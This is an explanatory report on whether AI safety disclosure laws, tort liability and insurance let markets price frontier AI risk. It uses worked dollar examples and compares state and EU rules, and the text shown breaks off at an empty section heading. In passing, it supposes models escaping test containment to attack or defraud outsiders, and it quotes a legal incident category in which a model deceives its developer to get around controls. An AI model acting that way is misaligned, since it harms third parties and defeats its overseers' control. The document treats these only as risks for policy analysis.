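# Disclosure as an input to insurance, liability and investor pricing of AI risk

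## The claim that public information lets markets price AI risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know more than anyone else about how dangerous those models are, because they run the safety tests, build the safeguards and see most of what goes wrong. They publish some of this information by choice and are legally required to report some of it. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report the risks of their models and the safeguards against them. The word disclosure covers both kinds of reporting, but a company can stop voluntary disclosure whenever it likes.

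A loose group of law professors, economists and insurance entrepreneurs argue that disclosure lets insurers, courts, investors and customers estimate how much harm an AI developer is likely to do and charge the developer for it. A company that pays more for taking bigger risks has a reason to reduce them. A government could also use such reports to write safety rules, but under the pricing approach no official has to decide which precautions a company should take.

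Many proponents of this claim want market pricing to work for catastrophic risk too, meaning the chance of very large harm such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the California act's threshold for a major incident as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The act caps the financial penalty at $1 million, or 0.1% of that damage figure, so anyone who wants developers to take the full size of such a harm into account needs more than the fine.

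### Harm to outsiders, and who pays for it

A customer who gets bad answers from a chatbot can cancel the subscription, which gives the developer a reason to improve the product. Harm to third parties, who are neither the developer nor its customers, carries no such penalty because they have no subscription to cancel. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company's computers without hurting the model's own developer or user.

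Suppose a developer tests its models in a poorly secured environment, with a 1 per cent chance each year that a model escapes and does $500 million of damage to strangers. The average loss is $5 million a year. Suppose also that better containment would cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of escape, saving the strangers an average of $2.5 million a year. The precaution is worth buying for society as a whole, but the developer would spend $2 million a year and receive none of the savings.

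A company internalises a cost when it bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others. If the developer had to pay for the damage, it would spend the $2 million to save $2.5 million. A carbon price works this way on fuel companies. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about frontier models, Weil and Arnold (2025) want legal liability to do the same for AI.

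This liability comes from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver hits a pedestrian while texting. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of someone blasting with dynamite, who must compensate a neighbour hit by rubble no matter how careful they were.

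The choice between negligence and strict liability changes what a court needs to know. In a negligence case the victim has to show what the developer should have done and didn't, so test results and records of safeguards can decide the case. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to show this, but still has to trace the harm to the model. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. They think it plausible that existing negligence law makes the developer liable. They are less hopeful about strict liability, because judges rarely add to the list of activities that count as abnormally dangerous, though Weil thinks they should add frontier AI.

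### What insurance adds

An insurer takes on a large uncertain loss in exchange for a smaller certain payment, the premium. The developer in the example might pay somewhat more than $5 million a year, and the insurer would owe the $500 million if the loss occurred. In underwriting, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it and at what price.

Insurers face two old problems. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss, as when a driver insured against theft stops locking the car. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to take insurance when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. In a town with equal numbers of brick and timber houses, fire might cost brick owners an average of $100 a year and timber owners $300. An insurer that can't tell the houses apart charges everyone $200. The brick owners find this too expensive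 and leave, so the insurer loses an average of $100 a year on each remaining timber house.

Both problems shrink if the insurer can see the locks and the walls. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists what an insurer can then do: leave part of each loss with the policyholder, set each premium on the individual risk, monitor behaviour, refuse cover to anyone who ignores a safety standard, and refuse claims after gross negligence. If these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, Trout speaks of a "net regulatory effect". Insurance has then made the world safer, on top of spreading the losses. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, though other organisations funded the research.)

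Insurers mostly do not know which AI models their clients run, how the clients govern them, or whether the controls the clients claim to have exist. This is the central complaint in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Until insurers know these things, they cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection.

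### From a report to a precaution in five steps

The claim depends on a chain of five steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. The developer discloses. In the example it reports how it contains models under test and how often the containment has failed. It may also leave the failures out. For years most companies hit by ransomware or espionage kept quiet about it, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount, because no law made them report and they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

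2. An outsider estimates the chance and size of harm. The outsider may be an underwriter, an expert witness or a share analyst. An honest report can still be too vague to yield a number. If the evidence fits any chance between 0.2 and 5 per cent, the average yearly loss could be anything from $1 million to $25 million.

3. The estimate enters a price. This can be a premium, a share price or a term in a customer's contract. It can also be the developer's expected damages, meaning what a court might award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The link fails when the price ignores the estimate. Most cyber insurers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a client that spent money on security often saw no discount. An insurer can also decline to name a price and write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. CSIS cites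 a press report from April 2026 that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

4. The developer sees the price. It may land on somebody else, for instance on the businesses that use a model under a contract capping the developer's liability. Or the developer may be judgment-proof: unable to pay the damages a court might award, and so not fully deterred by them. If the company in the example could pay at most $100 million, its expected bill would be $1 million a year instead of $5 million. Better containment would then save it half a million, for an outlay of $2 million.

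5. The developer takes more care. It might prefer to hire lawyers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cyber insurers who supplied lawyers to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, so as not to create evidence of negligence. That lowers the bill and leaves the danger where it was. A developer might also pay the higher price and carry on, if a lead of a few months over its rivals is worth more.

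Every step has to work, so even excellent reporting achieves little if insurers keep basing premiums on revenue. The prices, however, act in parallel. If an insurer refuses to cover a developer, the developer still faces the threat of damages, and the refusal may make that threat worse.

### Who makes the claim

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make the broadest version of this claim in *AI Governance through Markets*. They treat AI risk as a market failure in which the people who finance and buy AI cannot see its risks well enough to take them into account. Their remedy starts with standardised disclosure, in which developers report the same things in the same form so that outsiders can compare them. Insurers would then use the information to set premiums, standards and exclusions, auditors would check it, business and government buyers would use it to choose suppliers, and investors would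 study it before committing money.

Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets are enough on their own, and they concede that unsettled tort law makes insurers' work harder. Their main precedent is cyber insurance, which they credit with improving the analysis and pricing of risk even in its infancy. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers in the same market tried for two decades to collect the data and failed. The credibility of the general claim depends a good deal on which account is right.

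The AI Disclosures Project, led by the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly at the Social Science Research Council, makes a narrower version of the claim in more legal detail. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes governing AI as the United States governs the sale of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The paper argues that these filings would give auditors, insurers and researchers information they can use, and that companies that manage AI well would end up paying less for capital.

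Strauss and colleagues base their proposal for AI on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which requires a listed company to report a material incident within four business days and describe its defences every year. Under their proposal, a company would report an incident when, say, a model misprices loans or the company loses access to an outside model that its product depends on. Each year, it would also disclose who oversees its AI, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it relies on. Strauss and colleagues also want SEC guidance on what counts as material, and prosecutions for false claims about AI. They would undo changes made in 2012 that let large companies stay private, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside the reporting system when the proposal was written.

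Evidence that present filings fall short comes from 7,856 AI-related event reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model rated the tone of the 7,440 reports with enough text, and found 66.6 per cent positive and 18.4 per cent negative. The reports rarely mentioned safety. This is suggestive, but tone is a rough measure. Announcing a cloud contract doesn't hide a risk, and some of these companies may have had no bad news to report.

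A bigger limitation is that materiality measures harm to investors. The proposed trigger for disclosure is a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, compliance or results. If a model does $500 million of damage to strangers, that counts only to the extent that it affects the company through damages, fines or lost business. Securities law does leave some room for rare disasters, because the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* that the materiality of a possible event depends on its size as well as its probability. But the project's founders don't seem keen to use it. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) says that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. Their argument supports the chain from disclosure to pricing for commercial risks, but not for most catastrophic risks.

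Weil and Trout approach the question through insurance and are largely concerned with catastrophe. Weil would require developers to carry liability cover. An underwriter could consider how much computing power went into a model, how it performed on safety evaluations and how widely the developer has released it, and would charge extra where the evidence was unclear, a surcharge Weil calls "a tax on opacity". In the example above, an underwriter who can't tell whether the figure is 0.2 or 5 per cent will charge as if it were near 5, so a developer that can show it is 1 per cent will want to do so. Pricing can therefore prompt disclosure as well as depend on it.

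Someone still has to turn raw information into a risk model. Trout's employer sells that service, which includes technical standards, audits and the models insurers need before they can reward care, as Trout explains in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The tort scholar Catherine Sharkey, cited in *Operational Agency* (2026), predicts that once structured risk information lets actuaries sort clients into classes, AI liability insurance will develop as cyber insurance did.

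### The appeal to people wary of licensing

Many free-market writers distrust the main alternatives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* argues that proposals for a federal AI agency and for licensing advanced AI products tend to lack both detail and an empirical basis. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* presents Adam Thierer's defence of "permissionless innovation", under which experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws deal with specific abuses.

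Supporters of pricing AI risk see several advantages in it. Developers don't need prior permission, they choose the precautions for the systems they know best, and if the risk turns out to be small, the charge should fall without a legislative battle. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht welcomes a related plan because market forces would set the guardrails and avoid erratic government intervention. Weil and Arnold add that a costly rule needs broad agreement in advance that the danger is real, while liability needs less, because sceptics who expect no catastrophe don't expect to pay for one.

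The market route would still involve government. Weil wants compulsory insurance, and Strauss and colleagues want new filing duties and tougher enforcement. Van der Merwe and colleagues see merit in liability but would choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

### Two doubts

Markets may be unable to price AI risk at all. Insurers and investors usually estimate risk from past losses, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that such data is very hard to find for frontier AI. Weil and Arnold themselves reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, but insurers also have to set their premiums beforehand.

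The other doubt is whether a price, once formed, would change what the developer does. This doubt is most serious for tail risk, the risk of rare and extremely large losses. Weil, who wants insurers to do the pricing, expects such losses to have little effect on the premium, because an insurer that could never pay for them has little reason to charge for them.

Schwarcz and Wolff have both doubts but still favour mandatory reporting. They point out that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers would now know far more about which defences work.

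## Why disclosure and liability are said to need each other

Weil and Arnold argue that disclosure alone does little to make AI developers careful, but that it makes liability work better. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting to new liability. Others would let developers earn protection from lawsuits by being open or passing an audit.

Suppose a frontier developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to third parties. For $40 million a year, it can take a precaution, such as constantly monitoring how people use its models, that cuts the chance to 0.4 per cent. This lowers the expected harm by $60 million a year, from $100 million to $40 million, which is more than the precaution costs. Assume that liability, where it exists, is strict, that insurers charge exactly the expected loss, and that the developer tries only to keep its average costs down.

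With full disclosure and no liability, anyone can work out both the 1 per cent and the 0.4 per cent from what the developer publishes. But strangers bear the harm either way, so the developer would spend $40 million and get nothing back.

Now suppose developers are liable, but their insurer can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones. If half of them take the precaution, the average expected loss is $70 million, and everyone pays that as a premium. A careful developer also pays $40 million for the precaution, so it spends $110 million in all, while a careless one spends $70 million. The careful developers therefore have a financial reason to stop, and once they do, the premium rises to $100 million. A smaller pool hardly helps. In a pool of two, one developer's precaution lowers each premium by $30 million, which is still less than the precaution cost, and premiums fall only if the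 insurer notices the change. The insurer would learn very little from claims, because even ten developers, half of them careful, would cause a disaster only about once every fourteen years.

If the insurer can verify the precaution, it charges $100 million to a developer without it and $40 million to a developer with it, so taking the precaution lowers the premium by $60 million.

The final case is a developer that buys no insurance, has more than $10 billion to pay damages, knows its own risk and would certainly have to pay for any harm. The precaution cuts its expected damages from $100 million to $40 million, so it takes the precaution without disclosing anything.

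| Situation | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Does the precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, no liability | $0 | $40 million | No |
| Liability, insurer can't tell developers apart | $70 million | $110 million | No |
| Liability, insurer can verify the precaution | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Liability, solvent and uninsured developer that knows its risk | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |

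### When disclosure adds anything

Liability does not always need disclosure, since the uninsured developer kept its test results secret and still took the precaution. Public information can change the outcome only if a developer, unlike this one, has insurance, has too little money to pay damages, might escape paying them, or misjudges its own risk.

Insurance creates a need for information because it moves the loss to an insurer that can't see inside the company. But the information doesn't have to be public. A developer can show an underwriter its monitoring records under a confidentiality agreement and get the same discount as if it had published them. Public reporting matters more to people who can't demand records as a condition of doing business, such as the people a model might harm.

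Disclosure does less for a developer with few assets. A developer with less than about $6.7 billion to lose won't buy the $40 million precaution on its own account, because cutting its chance of losing everything by 0.6 percentage points is worth less to it than the precaution costs. A developer with $3 billion would save only $18 million in expected losses. Publishing test results doesn't change how much the developer has to lose. A law could require it to carry $10 billion of cover, but then an insurer would be involved again and would need information about the risk.

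A developer might also expect to win some cases in court. The precaution is then worth buying only if victims have at least a two-in-three chance of winning. Disclosure can raise that chance by giving victims evidence. Under negligence, the threshold drops to 40 per cent because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, but the court must be able to tell whether the developer took that care.

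Disclosure can also help a developer that gets its own risk wrong. Suppose it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent and that the precaution would cut this to 0.2 per cent. It expects the precaution to save $30 million, so it declines to spend $40 million on it. Incident reports from rivals might correct the mistake. This can work without an insurer, but only if the developer expects to pay for the harm.

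### The case for having both

In April 2025, Weil and Arnold submitted comments to the panel advising California's governor on frontier models, which had suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to internalise the costs they impose on society. They replied that a company that doesn't expect to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this. If victims can't sue, or if courts rarely enforce the law, the insurer expects few claims and the premium no longer reflects the risk. In the first row of the table, a compulsory policy would cost next to nothing with or without the precaution.

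They do see a use for transparency in contracts and lawsuits. If a developer and a business customer both know how often a model fails, they can agree in advance who pays for the failures, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Better information lets them assign the cost to whichever side can reduce it more cheaply. A stranger whose computers a model attacks has signed no contract, so the law has to decide who bears the loss. Reports and outside evaluations can still make the resulting lawsuit quicker and better informed.

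Weil and Arnold argue against replacing liability with rules based on the reports, because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Rules have to specify precautions early, while liability lets the company choose them and postpones judgment of that choice until the facts are known. Weil and Arnold accept that too many lawsuits can be a problem, particularly in fields like healthcare, where people get hurt even when everyone does their job properly. They worry less about this problem with extreme AI harms, because the event that triggers liability would be rare and obvious.

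Weil and Arnold take their evidence that transparency isn't enough from climate policy. The panel had written that third-party risk assessment could have realigned the incentives of fossil fuel companies. Weil and Arnold point out that the basic science has been reasonably clear for decades without realigning them. The panel also cited the Stern Review, an economic study for the British government, which put the cost of cutting emissions at only 1 per cent of world GDP a year. That figure assumed that governments would choose the most cost-effective policies, such as an economy-wide carbon price, and for the most part they haven't.

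The climate record shows that information alone can fail to prevent harm when outsiders bear it. It is weaker evidence for liability, because governments also knew the science and still shied away from charging for emissions, and they could do the same with AI risk. The analogy also assumes that victims can trace a harm to a particular AI system. Weil and Arnold think this will generally be feasible, but Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful. If an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw and write malware for it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. The threat of damages then has little effect, unless someone who does know has a duty to report it.

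### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some proposals treat disclosure as a substitute for liability by giving a safe harbour to developers that publish enough. Weil and Arnold oppose safe harbours that shield developers from broad liability in exchange for meeting light requirements. Companies can already cite good practice as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, so they don't need immunity to benefit from it. A safe harbour would also remove much of the reason to take precautions that the rules don't expressly require, while the size of the risk and the value of each precaution are uncertain. They add that granting a safe harbour for measures as light as transparency and third-party checks would be historically unusual.

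Illinois legislators considered a simple version of this exchange in 2026. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal-type conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

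The bill listed the topics the protocol had to cover but did not require any particular level of safety. A developer could have qualified with or without the $40 million precaution, and could have redacted its documents to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil thought it "pretty indefensible" to give near-total protection in return for such a weak requirement. The law professor Anat Lior objected to the standard of fault because a company's liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on its state of mind, and because intent would be very hard to prove.

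The bill stalled in the Illinois Senate's Assignments committee, and its return there on 22 May is the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the law requires leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow them.

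### Immunity in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, proposes a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year, or stay out. A certified developer would get a safe harbour from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

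A developer would lose the protection by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer that relied on that certifier would lose protection at once.

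Ball agrees that developers should internalise some of the harm their models do to outsiders, but he rejects the premise that tort law should make them pay for what their customers do. A phone company doesn't compensate the victims of telephone fraud. An electricity company may pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the current. Ball argues that intelligence goes into everything people do, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable, and a developer liable for all of it would be paying for "the negative externalities of civilization itself". Weil and Arnold use fossil fuels to show the need for a price, but Ball treats them as a warning about lawsuits, citing a California bill that would have let residents sue oil and gas companies over the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires on the theory that their products changed the climate and so caused the fires.

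Ball also distrusts the courts as a way of setting prices. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects that an injured American would sue Anthropic whether or not it was at fault. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

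The share that goes to lawyers is a good reason to look for another way of compensating people, but a developer's incentive to take care depends on what it might have to pay, not on who receives it. The comparison with phone companies is also shaky, because Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. If the developer can prevent a misuse more cheaply than anyone else, making it pay for the harm gives it a reason to do so.

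Suppose the $10 billion harm came from a customer's misuse. If the certifier requires the $40 million precaution, a certified developer spends $40 million and owes nothing, while a careful but uncertified one expects to spend $80 million. The developer therefore gets certified and the risk falls to 0.4 per cent, though victims now bear the remaining expected loss of $40 million a year. If the certifier overlooks the precaution, the developer pays for an audit but leaves the risk at 1 per cent, and victims bear an expected loss of $100 million a year. Certification can therefore prevent harm as well as liability does, but only if the certifier knows what to require. Weil and Arnold reject that premise when they say that best practice hasn't emerged yet. Ball's answer is to have certifiers compete and experiment.

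Ball also offers a variant in which the safe harbour applies only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, developers would either have no protection or get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume they had been careful unless the victim showed otherwise. The Illinois bill would have done the reverse, protecting developers only from claims over the largest harms. With no protection above the threshold, developers would keep the incentive that Weil cares about most. However, someone would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit to decide whether it could go ahead.

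### What became of the certification idea

Leicht likes the plan's reliance on markets but doubts it would work for the most powerful systems. A developer that believes it is about to change the world may not care much about being sued afterwards, so it could opt out. A government could intervene before release, but private certifiers would have little authority to do so. If certifiers take over the routine work, the state may never develop the expertise to intervene. Leicht also expects governments to exempt models they consider important to national security.

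His other objection is that developers would join to escape tort law, so the plan needs tort law to remain a threat, which weakens the case for fixing the faults Ball complains about. Immunity is worth nothing to a developer that nobody can sue, so voluntary certification depends on liability just as insurance does. This brings Ball closer to Weil and Arnold than the proposal suggests.

California then considered a version of the idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which legislators later dropped. Under the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state will designate expert auditors, but developers do not have to use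 them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Weil and Arnold had said that this was roughly the position under negligence law already.

Ball has also drafted a federal law that grants no immunity, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require any developer that has spent $1 billion or more on frontier research within three years to publish how it tests for catastrophic risk and when it would halt training or release. The draft describes tort law as better suited to AI than static regulation or licensing. For three years, it would also stop states from imposing several kinds of new duties on developers, including disclosure mandates. Even so, its combination of required disclosure and ordinary tort law is close to what Weil and Arnold asked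 for.

They also agree about contracts. In an earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests that developers and customers could share most risks by contract, and that customers would need some minimum disclosure to judge what they were buying. But he excludes catastrophic risks from that scheme, and he thinks liability alone does little about them because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If he is right, the last row of the table is too optimistic, because the developer would know about the $100 million and still leave it out of the decision. Weil's remedy is punitive damages, but increasing the damages doesn't help much if managers ignore the larger amount too.

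### Reporting before liability

Schwarcz and Wolff reject a different part of Weil and Arnold's argument, the premise that a developer with liability insurance will face a price that rewards care. More liability would make insurers more important, but the record of cyber insurance makes Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could measure the risk or know which safeguards to demand. They think the AI market would get stuck in the second row of the example, where everyone pays much the same. Insurers might then focus on reducing what their clients owe, for instance by requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

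That is why Schwarcz and Wolff call California "wise" to have chosen reporting. The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, relied more on liability, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener described its successor, the 2025 act, as more focused on transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the reports to help governments as well as insurers, though they admit that regulators will find it just as hard to decide which safeguards to require. They also accept that liability can work for some AI risks, and expect insurers to cope fairly well with self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count.

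Their argument is strong where developers rely on insurance, but weaker for a developer rich enough to cover its own losses, which doesn't need an underwriter to notice its precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff partly answer this by arguing that when insurers won't sell large policies, some companies may ignore catastrophic risks even though they could be sued. Ball raises much the same worry.

A reporting law does have one clear advantage over lawsuits as a source of data, in that it can cover failed safeguards and near misses that hurt no one. These should be much more common than the harms that lead to lawsuits. In a pool of ten developers, the $10 billion harm might not happen for a decade or more.

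California's 2025 act requires reports but leaves ordinary negligence law in place. Those reports can therefore serve the insurers and regulators Schwarcz and Wolff have in mind as well as the plaintiffs Weil and Arnold have in mind. The remaining dispute is whether to add stricter liability now, as Weil wants, or to collect several years of reports first.

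## What developers disclose and how much of it can be priced

To price a developer's risk, an underwriter needs to know how often incidents happen, how much damage they do and how good the safeguards are. An insurer with many clients also needs to know how many of them depend on the same model, because one fault could bring claims from all of them. The disclosure laws of California, New York and the European Union produce plenty of information about safeguards and some confidential information about incidents, but very little about the size of losses or who depends on which model.

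### What the rules require

California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

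The act defines catastrophic risk by size and cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Investors' losses on their shares don't count as damage.

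New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

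Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Companies that supply such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 with more detailed commitments. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these would help others assess or reduce the risk.

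| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

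Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Fines can be much larger in Europe, where a company with €20 billion of turnover could owe up to €600 million. None of these fines is a charge for the harm itself. The American ones apply when a large developer fails to disclose, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. A developer that followed its framework but still caused a disaster would owe nothing under either state's act if it reported the disaster on time.

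### Which rules are in force

California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). As of December 2026, New York's act is a few weeks from taking effect. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, which requires yearly audits, also takes effect in 2027.

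President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. An executive order can't override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. If one does, the supply of data from state laws could stop soon after it started.

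### What only the agencies see

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk a large developer finds in its internal use of its models. Both are exempt from the state's public records law because the legislature thought publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. New York has the same two reports and the same exemption.

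Outsiders will get only anonymised totals from the incident reports, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. So in December 2026 no insurer can look up how many incidents developers have reported to either state. The New York department that will receive the reports also supervises insurance companies, but the state's act lets it pass the reports to other government bodies and makes no provision for passing them to insurers.

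The confidential material may well concern the most dangerous models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help the states, but an insurer would still have to ask the developer for the information.

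The case for secrecy here is reasonable. A developer has less to fear from a report that only an agency will read, and a law that published every report might get fewer or vaguer ones. But secrecy also keeps the best incident data from the insurers who set premiums.

### Sorting the material by what it helps to price

Developers wrote their published frameworks and model reports for regulators and the public, so an underwriter has to search them for numbers. The table shows where each quantity might come from.

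| What a price needs | What the public sees | What only an agency sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often incidents happen | Cases that developers choose to publish; state totals from 2027 | Individual incident reports | Most near misses; how heavily people used the models |
| Size of losses | Almost nothing | A short description of each incident; in the EU, the harm and estimates of severity | Dollar figures |
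| Quality of safeguards | Frameworks and summaries of assessments | Risks from internal use; in the EU, full model reports | How much each safeguard lowers the risk |
| Dependence on one model | Nothing | Nothing routine | Which businesses rely on which model, and for what |

#### How often

The state reports will cover far fewer incidents than the phrase "incident reporting" suggests. California and New York recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

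- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a model escapes a test and does $500 million of damage to other people's computers, but nobody is hurt, the damage is below the $1 billion threshold. On a natural reading, the incident then has to be reported only if the model also deceived the developer. Theft of a model's weights has to be reported only if someone is killed or injured. The EU code is broader. It covers serious harm to property and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

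The largest incidents are too rare for a count of them to show how likely they are. If ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar disaster in a year, there is a 90 per cent chance that none occurs. At 5 per cent each, that chance is still 60 per cent. A total of zero in California's first report would therefore do little to distinguish a safe industry from one five times as dangerous. Data on near misses could reveal the difference much sooner, but most near misses fall outside these definitions.

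An incident count is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the model. Ten incidents would be alarming in a million uses but might not be in a hundred billion. Neither state requires developers to report usage.

#### How large

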